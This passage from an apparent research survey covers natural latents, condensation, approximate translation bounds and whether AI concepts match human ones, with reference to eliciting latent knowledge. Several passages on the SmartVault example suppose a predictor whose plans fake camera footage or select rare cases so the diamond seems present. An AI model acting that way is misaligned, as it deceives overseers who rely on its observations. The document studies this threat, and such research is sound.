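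Where the guarantee applies, a function from Bob's latents to Alice's exists, but it might be very long, and Alice would still have to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate would have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. The theorem also doesn't establish that any particular human concept is a natural latent. Temperature is a good candidate because it can be estimated from many different parts of a gas. It is much harder to name two observables that would each be enough to determine whether a person is happy or a decision is just.

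### Condensation

A natural latent captures what all the observables have in common. But people also have concepts that concern only some of the observables, such as the shape of one tree in a photograph of a forest. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, can handle these.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains its theory through the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerks keep the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks a set of questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The clerks aim to organise the notebooks so that they fetch as little text as possible. The notebooks correspond to latents and the questions to observables, and the clerk must always be able to reconstruct an observable from the notebooks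 tagged with it.

The number of bits fetched can't be smaller than the joint entropy of the observables in question, which is the amount of information they contain together. If a set of latents reaches this minimum for every possible set of questions, it is a *perfect condensation*. The two newspapers have one. The table gives the number of bits that a clerk would fetch under four ways of organising the same information:

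| Notebooks | Question about X₁ | Question about X₂ | Question about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S tagged with both, A with X₁, B with X₂ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All of X₁ tagged with X₁, all of X₂ with X₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| S, A and B together, tagged with both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S and A together, tagged with both; B with X₂ | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Smallest possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the arrangement with three separate notebooks reaches the minimum every time. If the newspapers are stored whole, the clerk fetches S twice when someone asks about both. Putting everything in one notebook compresses the data just as well overall, but the clerk has to fetch all of it to answer any question. Filing A under both newspapers wastes a bit whenever someone asks about X₂ alone.

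Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same observables must correspond to each other. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes this correspondence as holding between each latent combined with all those above it, which are the latents that contribute to the same observables and to others as well. Individual latents don't always correspond. In the newspaper example, Alice might use S, A and B, while Bob replaces A with C, the bit that records whether S and A differ. His condensation is also perfect, since S and C are enough to reconstruct A. A and C alone carry no information about each other, but the pair (S, A) determines the pair (S, C) and vice versa. S has nothing above it, so Alice's S must correspond to Bob's S on its own.

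Gillen and Chiang showed that the equivalence of natural latents is a special case of this result. Given a natural latent over some observables, one can tag it with all of them and give each observable its own notebook. A notebook's text can rely on the notebooks above it, so only the new information counts, and the result is a perfect condensation with the natural latent at the top. If two agents do this with different natural latents, the top latents of their condensations must match.

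The agreement theorem for perfect condensations gives more detail than Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, but it requires both agents to organise their latents well, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's lets Bob organise his in any way as long as they mediate. Common kinds of model don't meet the stronger requirement. Gillen and Chiang considered data in which 36 points fall into four clusters, and the clusters fall into two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores very badly on most subsets of the points. So does a model that generates all the points at once from a single random vector. A model with variables for the groups and clusters scores much better, though still not perfectly, because a few points aren't enough to determine the exact centre of a cluster.

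Some data has no perfect condensation. One example is three bits in which X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses and X₃ records whether they differ. A perfect condensation requires each shared latent to be recoverable from any one of the observables it contributes to, but any two of these bits are independent, so no two can share an informative latent. Each bit therefore needs its own notebook, and answering a visitor who asks about all three takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2 bits of information. Demski points out that even an approximately perfect condensation may be impossible in such cases. Demski also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial and hard to justify except by its results, and notes that the theory ignores the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks.

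Eisenstat has since looked for weaker conditions that still give a useful correspondence. In *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat 2026), he discusses a random walk, in which a point moves up or down by one unit at each step. One agent might summarise the walk by recording the point's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might divide the walk at different times. The two agents' variables don't match one to one, but a few variables from one summary are enough to predict a variable in the other fairly reliably. One-to-one matches require, among other things, that different latents contribute to clearly different sets of observables. A tree and one of its branches may not meet this condition if people need to see the branch to work out the tree's approximate shape.

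Whether neural networks meet any of these conditions is an empirical question. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) applied a version of the score to features extracted from small language models, including GPT-2. The score ranked different extraction methods sensibly, but he did not test whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts. One test he proposes is to train two feature extractors from different random starting points and check whether their main concepts agree.

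## How much of the guarantee survives when the conditions hold only approximately?

Real-world concepts rarely meet the exact conditions of the theorem about Alice and Bob, since even a one-in-a-million misprint in a newspaper breaks them. A useful guarantee has to hold despite small errors and put an upper limit on how much of Alice's concept could be missing from Bob's latents. Wentworth and Lorell proved a version that does both.

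### Errors in bits

They measure errors using *entropy*, the uncertainty in a variable:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the variable's possible values, and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question whose answer is 90% likely to be yes has 0.469 bits. H(R | X₁) is the average uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows X₁.

Alice's latent R has a redundancy error of at most ε_red if H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂) are both at most ε_red. The mediation error of Bob's latent M, ε_med, is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once M is fixed. It equals the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the real joint distribution of M, X₁ and X₂ from the joint distribution they would have if M mediated perfectly. The KL divergence of a distribution P from another distribution Q is the average number of bits of evidence that one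 observation gives for P over Q when P is true.

The approximate theorem is

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but for two observables it also follows from a short argument:

1. Someone who knows M and then looks at X₁ is left with at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R. So H(R | M) is at most ε_red plus whatever X₁ adds about R.
2. X₁ can't add more about R than it adds about R and X₂ together.
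3. X₁ adds at most ε_med bits about X₂. Someone who also knows X₂ has at most ε_red bits left to learn about R, so X₁ can add at most that much more.

The total is ε_red + ε_med + ε_red. If the two observables have different redundancy errors, the argument uses each of them once.

### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is in effect the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂, the bias is M, and the median of the first batch is R.

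The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med = 0. The first batch determines R exactly. The second batch nearly always determines it too, unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only when the bias is between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. The bias falls in that range with probability 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit, which suggests an error of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

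The bound is therefore 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Only one of the batches contributes an error, so counting the batches' errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The median contains about 1 bit, so the bias determines nearly all of it.

### Two bits that agree 90% of the time

The theorem is much less helpful when the observables are noisier. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair bits that agree 90% of the time:

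| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁ = 0** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **X₁ = 1** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

All four combinations are possible, so no exact natural latent exists, just as with the misprinted newspaper.

Let Alice use the first bit as her latent, R = X₁. Its redundancy error with respect to X₁ is zero. Someone who sees only X₂ is 90% sure of R, which leaves

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

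If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the general bound is 0 + 2 × 0.469 ≈ 0.94 bits. R contains only 1 bit, so this bound rules out almost nothing. Counting the two redundancy errors separately gives a bound of 0 + 0.469 = 0.469 bits. This is the true worst case, because Bob can reach it by using X₂ as his latent.

Bob might instead believe in a hidden fair bit that X₁ and X₂ both copy, each with an independent probability a of getting it wrong. The copies differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so 2a(1 − a) = 0.1 and a ≈ 0.053. Putting 0.053 and 0.947 into the entropy formula gives about 0.30 bits. Bob makes the same predictions whichever latent he uses, but the quality of the translation varies:

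| Bob's latent | Left undetermined about X₁ | Best guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 bits | never |
| The hidden bit | 0.30 bits | 5.3% of the time |
| X₂ | 0.469 bits | 10% of the time |

The hidden bit comes from 1975 work by the information theorist Aaron Wyner, which *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects to natural latents. The two bits share 0.531 bits of information, but Wyner proved that any latent that fully explains their agreement must carry at least 0.873 bits about them.

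Could Alice avoid the problem by choosing a better concept? *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives an equation that limits her options. It counts as redundancy error whatever the second observable would still teach someone about the latent after they had seen the first, and the other way round. For any latent and any two observables,

total redundancy error = information the latent carries about the pair − information the pair shares + mediation error

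An exact mediator for the noisy bits therefore has a total redundancy error of at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits. A constant has no redundancy error, but it leaves all 0.531 bits of agreement unexplained. Alice can reduce either error by accepting more of the other, but she can't eliminate both, because the noise is in the observables.

How much an error matters depends on the concept. If two observables follow a joint bell curve, the best exact mediator has a redundancy error that approaches half a bit per observable as their correlation approaches 1. Something similar happens if Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the same biased die. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit of information however long the runs are. But if both already know the bias to several decimal places, the missing half bit hardly matters.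 For a question like "Is the diamond in the room?", missing half a bit could mean a wrong answer 11% of the time.

### Why it helps to group observables

The bound would have been useless if Carol had treated each of her flips as a separate observable, because one flip is weak evidence of which side will win a batch of 1,000. After seeing a single head, she should give heads about a 75% chance of winning, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Twice that is more than the 1 bit she wants to recover.

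Mediation errors also accumulate as the number of observables grows. The total error is the information the second observable carries about the first given M, plus the information the third carries about the first two given M, and so on. With 1,000 observables there are 999 such terms, and if each were 0.01 bits, the total would be about 10 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the observables. For 1,000 rolls of a die, they suggest treating the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the rest as X₂. Each half gives a good estimate of the bias, and any dependence left between rolls in the same half no longer counts as an error. But the concept still has to be recoverable from each group. If every camera in the SmartVault shows the same fake, sorting the footage into two groups won't reveal that the diamond is gone.

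### Tiny mixtures

The bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an article from 2024, shows by counterexample that a small disagreement about these probabilities can cause more than a small error in translation.

A channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. If it works, X₂ is a copy of X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is random and unrelated to X₁. Alice assigns a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

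Alice can use the whole message as her latent, which mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of only about a million divided by 2⁵⁰, or roughly a billionth of a bit. Bob thinks there is almost nothing to explain, so he can use an empty latent, which is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Each latent is very nearly natural under its owner's model, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. With a longer message and suitable odds, the gap between the latents can be exponentially larger than the divergence.

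It is debatable whether 50 bits is a small disagreement. It is tiny next to a million bits, but it means each agent gives odds of about a quadrillion to one against the other's view. The article suggests that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness here. One commenter on the article argued that a little information *should* sometimes change people's concepts a lot. For example, a short paper reporting a decisive experiment might lead neuroscientists to adopt a new theory and divide the brain up differently.

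*Minimal motivation of natural latents*, also from 2024, calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole, but argues that the agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, since they make different predictions. This would be easy in the channel example. If the first 100 bits came out correctly, Bob would have 100 bits of evidence against his view, enough to make him think the other view more likely.

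The reply is weaker for the SmartVault. If a person and the predictor disagree about what a complicated plan will do, settling the disagreement may require carrying out the plan. An experiment can also settle only what people can observe, and the worry is about plans that corrupt the observations.

Alice and Bob could partly repair the guarantee by constructing their latents through *resampling*, which means drawing a fresh value for each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, they would agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. A general bound of this kind exists, but it gets worse as the number of observables grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* takes another approach. A latent that is natural over a mixture of several distributions is also natural over each of them if small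 changes to the mixture's proportions don't affect the latent's errors.

### Neural networks with nearly the same outputs

A similar gap appears in the mathematics of neural networks. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, studied a family of models that includes many language models and image classifiers. These models turn an input into a vector f(x), give each possible output a vector g(y), and calculate probabilities from how well the two match:

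P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, a linear transformation turns one model's vectors into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only close in KL divergence. They built pairs of models in which the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the vectors stayed almost completely unrelated by a standard linear measure.

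KL divergence gives little weight to very unlikely outputs. Two models may both assign nearly all the probability to "cat" for a picture, yet differ greatly in the relative probabilities they assign to "spaceship" and "chair". Those differences hardly affect the divergence, but they can reflect a completely different arrangement of the vectors. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based on log probabilities that does limit how far the representations can differ. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related bound for a distance between logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

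Nielsen and colleagues also trained the same image classifier twice. In one model's two-dimensional map, trucks lay between cars and ships, while in the other's they lay between cars and horses. The models had similar test losses, but their predictions were not close in KL divergence, so the result shows only that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations. A failure to match linearly also doesn't rule out a more complicated translation, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it is linear.

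### What if the model predicts better than we do?

A capable predictor will disagree with people about many things, which is what makes it useful. The theorem can still hold despite some of this disagreement, because the proof doesn't use all of Alice's probabilities. It requires only that Bob's latent mediate in Bob's model and that Alice's concept be nearly redundant under *Bob's* probabilities, so Alice and Bob can disagree about everything else.

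Suppose Alice thinks that a jeweller's tests in the morning and evening will always give the same result, so she uses a single concept for both, "the diamond is there today". The predictor allows for a thief who may come at noon, and assigns a 10% probability to the results differing. If each test is equally likely to pass or fail, this is the same as the case of the two noisy bits, and Alice's guarantee is just as weak. Her one question has also become two, because the diamond may be there in the morning and gone by the evening. If the predictor assigned only a 1% probability to the results differing, at most 0.08 bits would be left undetermined.

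People could check this condition by sampling many pairs of results from the predictor and counting how often they agree. But the errors in the theorem are averages, so a yes-or-no concept that fails in one case in a million has an error of only about 0.00002 bits. A search over plans might still select exactly that case.

### The algorithmic version

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* uses no probabilities. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In the story, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender, who is also a Solomonoff inductor, points to a picture on the menu to check, then brings what the customer expected. The puzzle is how they agree on a category of drink after so few examples.

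The answer treats each drink as a string of data and looks for a string L that describes what the drinks have in common. Each drink also gets a string of its own for its remaining details. The two conditions become:

- **Mediation:** L and all the individual strings together are close to the shortest description of the whole collection, with each drink computed from L and its own string.
- **Redundancy:** for each drink taken alone, L and one individual string are close to the shortest description of that drink.

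Roughly, a mediating L contains everything relevant to more than one drink, and a redundant L contains only what every drink shares. The theorem is that a short program can compute any redundant string from any mediating one. So if the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, a short program can compute each string from the other.

This does relax the requirement that the agents agree on predictions. Differences in their starting assumptions count as differences between the machines that run their programs, and they add to the error only the bits needed to simulate one machine on the other. So the 50-bit disagreement about the channel should add about 50 bits to the error, rather than a million.

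In exchange, both agents must have the same strings, and they can rely only on background knowledge that they share. A predictor trained on more footage than anyone could watch meets the first condition only for the data that people also have. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general. A reviewer also pointed out that the article lacked a rigorous example of this kind of natural latent.

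The theorem's error also includes terms that grow with the logarithm of the strings' length. These terms matter little for a concept that takes thousands of bits to describe, such as a kind of drink. But whether the diamond is in the vault is a single bit, and an error of even a few bits leaves it undetermined.

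## Do natural abstractions depend on the observer's scale, interests and data?

The theorem about Alice and Bob assumes that they divide some of their observations into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate regions of space or stretches of time, and assume that the two agents agree on them or can come to agree. If the agents divide the observations differently, the theorem may not guarantee a shared concept. In the newspaper example, both papers print the coin toss S, and each also prints a toss of its own, A or B. A different division of the same four printed results could put both copies of S in X₁, and A and B in X₂. These parts are independent, so Bob can fully explain their relationship with a latent that never changes, and nothing guarantees that he has a concept of S.

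An observer that divides up the world differently, or looks at it on another scale, might therefore have different natural latents. An observer with different goals might too, if it has no use for some of what it observes. This matters for eliciting latent knowledge because an AI model's sensors, training data and objective may be unlike anything in human experience.

### The gas in the box

The main argument that natural abstractions don't depend on the observer concerns a gas in a sealed box. Molecules in ordinary air collide billions of times a second, and each collision increases any error in an estimate of their motion. If each collision made the error ten times larger, someone who measured the molecules to 20 decimal places would lose track of them after about 20 collisions. A measurement a thousand times more precise would let them track the molecules for only three more collisions.

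The total energy, number of molecules and volume of a gas in a box stay the same, so errors in measuring them don't grow over time. After a short time, these quantities contain all the information anyone can still use to predict the gas. John Wentworth argues in *The Plan* (2025) that this is a property of the gas and not of any mind. It applies equally to a human, an alien and a superintelligence, since no real observer knows the starting conditions perfectly.

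*Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, also by Wentworth, suggests a more general version. Imagine a function that takes a million bits and returns a 0 or 1, chosen by coin toss for each possible input. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits still has 2⁵⁰ possible inputs to consider. Almost exactly half of these output 1, so the probability of a 1 typically differs from one half by only about 1 in 70 million. Nearly all functions with many inputs behave like this. Quantities that people can predict despite small gaps in their knowledge are therefore rare, and every observer with such gaps has to rely on them. However, the laws of physics are not a random function, and Wentworth offered the idea as a direction for research.

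A commenter on that article described a conserved quantity that is useless to most observers. In the example, there is a row of coins, and the laws of physics turn over an even number of them at each step, so the parity of the number of heads (whether it is odd or even) never changes. If the steps otherwise scramble the coins thoroughly, this parity is an exact natural latent between an earlier and a later view of the whole row. But an observer who can't see one of the coins has no information about the parity, and can't use the coins they do see to predict the same coins later. Their only natural latent is a constant. By contrast, missing one molecule hardly affects an estimate of a gas's energy. The gas argument therefore works for quantities that observers can estimate from many rough observations, but not for every conserved quantity.

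### What if someone cares about a single molecule?

Pressure may seem natural only because people care about large-scale behaviour. Someone who only wanted to predict one molecule's position might have no use for it.

Wentworth answers that pressure, temperature and volume would still be adequate summaries for this person. They sum up everything that rough measurements taken now reveal about the gas's later state, which includes the molecule's position. But he allows that someone who cares only about the tenth binary digit of the position needs no abstractions, because no realistic measurement will help them predict it better than chance.

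In a sharper form of the objection, the possible detailed states of the gas can be sorted either by pressure or by the molecule's position. Knowing a state's pressure gives almost no information about the molecule's position, so tracking pressure doesn't help someone who cares only about position. Wentworth replies that observers can't freely choose what to track. Their measurements determine which states they can tell apart, and they can choose only how much of that information to discard. Someone without extremely precise measurements can't predict the molecule's position, however much they care about it.

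This only partly answers the objection. It shows that the person who cares about one molecule can't find anything better than the usual variables, but not that they will keep those variables. They could throw away pressure too, since it doesn't help. The guarantee Wentworth and Lorell proved holds whatever Bob wants, but only if his latents mediate between the gas now and the gas later, and they no longer do if he throws away pressure.

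Wentworth accepts that natural abstractions depend on what the observer can measure. They may also depend on goals, if we define them as summaries for predicting one chosen quantity rather than everything the observer can track. He still expects capable agents to converge, because agents often don't know in advance what they will need. In a game that reveals how to win only near the end, a good player spends the early stages gathering resources and information that would help with many possible endings. Goals like this reward general intelligence, including the ability to learn new abstractions when they become useful. General intelligence also makes an agent's original senses less important. People can't see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras. Two agents that keep extending what they can measure might end up tracking much the same things.

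If an AI developed a strange goal involving arrangements of molecules during training, some of its concepts might change to suit the goal, but nobody knows how quickly or completely this would happen. Developers could check for such changes throughout training, but this would fail if concepts shifted so easily that it took a trillion checks. Redefining a natural abstraction as a good summary for *most* observers wouldn't help much either if observers differ widely.

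The training objective takes the place of an interest for the SmartVault's predictor. The predictor has to forecast the whole picture, so training pushes it to keep any information in the earlier footage that helps predict the later footage. Training on rewards alone pushes an AI system less strongly to keep such information. The system can drop anything that doesn't affect its rewards, including things people would like to ask about.

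### Harwood's pixel game

Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when agents share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they are similar. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one, and a tarantula doesn't have the brain to form the concept "Bulgaria", even if it is exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that the hypothesis only covers agents with similar senses, surroundings and mental capacity. Harwood therefore describes a case in which only the goals differ.

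Two agents play a game on a 6 × 6 grid whose squares each start out black or white at random. They can move a cursor around the grid and flip the colour of the square it is on. Agent A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Agent B scores a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the middle 4 × 4 block. With enough memory, either agent could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares. If their programs have to be short, Harwood expects A to use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to use "rim" and "middle". Knowing which half a square is in gives no clue about whether it is on the rim, because each half contains ten rim squares and eight middle squares.

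Harwood concludes that the hypothesis needs so many conditions that it is nearly trivial. If two agents must have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals before they share abstractions, it isn't surprising that they do.

Wentworth replied in the comments that agents don't need similar goals or constraints to converge, and that a failure to converge across different goals would refute the hypothesis. The agents do need mostly the same environment, and their goals have to reward fairly general abilities. Agents with very different senses would need to be more capable before they converged. He also expects each environment to have a discrete set of natural abstractions, rather than a continuous range of slightly different concepts, though weaker agents may use different subsets of it. An agent could do without natural abstractions, for example by simulating the world at the quantum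 level, but this might take exponentially more computation, and other ways of avoiding them might take exponentially more training data.

The argument from efficiency explains why neither agent in Harwood's game would list the squares one by one, but it doesn't favour halves over rims, because each grouping is efficient for the agent that uses it. The game is also an unusual environment. Its starting colours are random, so no square provides any information about another, and the grid has no natural latents for the agents to converge on. All the structure comes from the scoring rules. The game therefore shows that goals can create concepts where the environment has no structure of its own, but not that goals can displace concepts like temperature, which reflect structure in the environment.

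A commenter pointed out that if A and B played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. By the same reasoning, a predictor of human behaviour would benefit from learning human concepts, including those that exist only because people care about them. Harwood's own example of honeybees suggests that this learning isn't automatic. People can understand the dances bees use to tell each other where to find nectar, but only because some people wanted to and spent years studying bees.

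Harwood suggests ways to make the hypothesis more precise. One, which he credits to Alex Altair, is that a small change to an agent's goal should change its abstractions only slightly, and that very different abstractions should require an enormously different goal. Another is to prove that agents can't do better than chance at a goal unless it can be expressed in natural abstractions. For example, nobody can effectively pursue a goal that depends on the tenth digit of the molecule's position. Harwood knew of no work that had established either claim.

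### Theories at different scales

Critics argue that even the gas, the standard example of a natural abstraction, involves choices by the observer. Calculating its entropy in classical physics requires dividing its possible states into cells, and the laws of motion don't determine how large the cells should be. The entropy also rises only in a description that leaves out fine detail, since the entropy of the exact probability distribution never changes.

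This objection is stronger for entropy than for the quantities in Wentworth's argument. Changing the size of the cells adds a constant to the entropy, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same. The time between observations matters more. If two observations are a fraction of a millisecond apart, sound waves and swirls in the gas also carry information from one to the other. Over an hour, the energy may be the only thing worth tracking in a sealed, well-insulated box. Over several years, heat escapes through the walls and even the energy stops being informative. The observer chooses the interval, and the physics then determines the natural latents. Choosing an interval is a choice of observables, so the theorem still holds once Alice and Bob choose the same interval.

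Another objection is that temperature doesn't correspond to a single microscopic property. In a simple gas, it reflects the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but radiation has a temperature without containing any molecules. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which requires only that the temperature can be determined from each part of a system. These differences could make a translation longer, though, because the function from microscopic variables to temperature has to cover each case.

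A deeper worry is that physics might be a patchwork of theories with different concepts at different scales, rather than a single hierarchy in which each theory follows smoothly from a more detailed one. For example, bright lines form on the floor of a swimming pool where the water's surface bends many rays of light together. The brightness at these lines comes out as infinite if we treat light as rays, but finite, with fine fringes around the lines, if we treat it as waves. To understand the fringes, physicists use ideas from both theories. There is a similar gap between Einstein's theory of gravity and Newton's. If the speed of light goes to infinity in Einstein's equations, the single measure of distance in spacetime breaks down into separate measures for space and time. If physics is such a patchwork, a mind that learned about the world at another scale might not arrive at our concepts.

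Wherever the theorem's conditions hold, the ray theory's natural latents carry over to the wave theory, even if one theory doesn't turn smoothly into the other. The theorem gives no guarantee at the bright lines, where the ray theory's predictions are wrong. The patchwork picture is therefore mainly a problem for the hope that one set of concepts works at every scale.

### Data that people collected

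If AI models develop similar concepts, the reason may be that they all learned from records of the same human-scale world. Ordinary cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, at frame rates that suit human vision, and microphones cover roughly the range of human hearing. People also decide what to photograph and write about. If this shared data explains the similarity, then the similarity isn't good evidence that the world has only one natural description.

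Adding more varied data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, may not remove the problem, because people also designed the instruments that collect these data and chose what to point them at. A model trained only on data about galaxies or folding proteins might organise its representations around quantities that have no everyday counterpart.

This argument weakens some of the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it doesn't affect the theorem. It is also a mild reason for optimism about the SmartVault, because a predictor trained on ordinary footage has the same observables as the people asking it questions. This overlap depends on current training methods and could change if AI systems began to collect their own data with instruments they designed.

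### Convergent abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes the less ambitious claim that learners develop similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures, but that a change in the data, the pressures or the learner's design may end the similarity. The paper bases this on an analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but have similar bodies, because the same shape suits all of them for swimming fast. The similarity also depends on their having a backbone. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one, and look very different.

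Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Computation always takes resources, so any learner benefits from short descriptions. Describing an apple atom by atom takes around 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are often enough to predict what it will do. The article therefore predicts that aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of objects. Aliens that lived at our scale, where metres, seconds and kilograms are convenient units, would probably also have concepts like "liquid" and "container". They would be more likely to have "money" and "promise" if they had studied Earth.

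Image classifiers mostly label ordinary photographs as people do, but this agreement can be fragile. A change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required the answers to be consistent. The changes needed to fool these classifiers made sense to people. For example, the change that made a cloud register as a mountain added a dark outline and turned the white of the cloud into snow. The new design had moved the classifiers' concepts closer to human ones.

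In the SmartVault, the search over plans could put the same kind of pressure on the predictor's concept of a diamond.

One commenter doubted that the convergent and natural abstraction hypotheses differ, and argued that practically every learner is under pressure to predict well and to save time and memory. In this view, if these pressures are enough to produce the same concepts, then the convergent abstractions are also natural. If learners must share further pressures, the claim of convergence is too weak to be interesting. This is a fair point about the definitions, but it leaves open which pressures are enough, and the answer could be different for "temperature" and "promise".

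Commenters also disagreed about whether natural concepts need a natural measure of similarity. People often think of concepts as clusters of similar things, but what counts as similar depends on how we describe them. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may be spread out when described by hue, saturation and lightness. On the convergent view, learners might agree just because they describe things in similar ways. A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory doesn't depend on such choices. If we draw dots from two groups and then smoothly distort the picture until no clusters are visible, each dot's position still carries as much information about its group as before. The critic was not convinced that this makes any description objectively best for prediction.

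The theorem partly supports the defender. Mediation and redundancy stay the same if we relabel the values of X₁ without merging any, so Alice and Bob don't need a common measure of similarity. But they still need to agree on what goes into X₁ and what goes into X₂.

### When do different goals favour the same information?

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), an article on preferences over information, uses a simple mathematical model to study when agents with different goals would form the same abstractions. In the model, an agent sees the state of the world and writes itself a message, which can take only k values. It then chooses an action based on the message alone. The agent's abstraction is the way it sorts states into messages.

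If the goals can be anything, agreement on how to sort states is almost impossible. *Blackwell's theorem*, a standard result in decision theory, implies that one way of sorting is at least as good as another for every possible goal only if we can produce the second message from the first, perhaps by adding noise. Two different ways of sorting states into the same number of groups never meet this condition, so each is better for some goals. Any way of sorting is the best one for some goal, since we could reward the agent for naming the group the state belongs to.

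Agents can agree when they care about the same outcomes and have the same means of reaching them, even if they rank the outcomes differently. In a rough version of one of the article's examples, there are 20 equally likely states, each with one of four colours and one of five shapes. The agent asks for whichever prize it wants and names either a colour or a shape. It gets the prize 99% of the time if it names the right colour, always if it names the right shape, and gets nothing if it answers wrongly.

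| Possible messages | What the message reports | Chance of getting the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Colour | 99% |
| 4 | Shape, with two of the shapes combined | 80% |
| 5 | Colour | 99% |
| 5 | Shape | 100% |

Agents with four messages should report the colour and agents with five should report the shape, whichever prize they want. Colour and shape are independent, so the two groups' messages share no information. If people were limited to four messages and an AI had five, the AI's message would not help answer a human question about colour, even though the AI wanted the same prize in the same world.

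In another, more encouraging example from the article, naming the colour still works 99% of the time, but the perfectly reliable method works only in certain states, which depend on the desired prize. All agents with four messages report the colour. Agents with a fifth message use it differently depending on the prize they want, but each only divides one of the colour groups further, so any of their messages still reveals the colour. The extra messages can raise the chance of success by at most one percentage point, so disagreements about how to use them don't matter much.

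*Natural Abstraction* concludes that an environment that leads agents to agree at one capacity may lead them to use unrelated abstractions at another. It also suggests that an agent may be able to use an abstraction too large for it to hold in mind, just as people can reason about the DNA of trees without memorising the sequences. This might reduce the disagreement, but there is no formal model of how much.

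The examples prove only that such environments are possible. The model treats each state as an item without parts, so it can't represent a quantity like temperature, which an observer can estimate from many different places. It also doesn't account for how much computation an agent needs, which is central to Wentworth's reply to Harwood. Still, the model covers agents that Wentworth and Lorell's theorem leaves out. An agent with very few messages usually has to discard some of the information that connects its observations, so its latents don't mediate between them.

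### What this means for a translation target

A diamond stays the same for a long time, and one can recognise it by its hardness, its weight or the way it bends light. If Wentworth is right and "diamond" is a natural abstraction, any sufficiently capable predictor should have a corresponding concept, whatever its sensors and objective, and developers could concentrate on finding it. The theorem guarantees such a concept only in cases that meet its conditions.

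If "diamond" is merely convergent, the translation target depends on how developers train the predictor. They could make a shared concept more likely by using footage at a human scale and choosing a design that leads to human-like concepts. But a concept in one version of the predictor might be missing from the next, so they would have to check again after changing the data, architecture or objective. Training predictors with different sensors and objectives would help to show whether "diamond" is natural or merely convergent. If it is natural, it should appear in all the capable predictors.

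On the patchwork view, some questions may have no translation target. A question would still have one if the predictor only described the vault in finer detail. The problem is more serious when, as in the example with colours and shapes, a more capable agent replaces a familiar concept with one that serves its purpose better and keeps no information about the old one. A reporter that reads only the predictor's internal states can't recover information that those states no longer contain.

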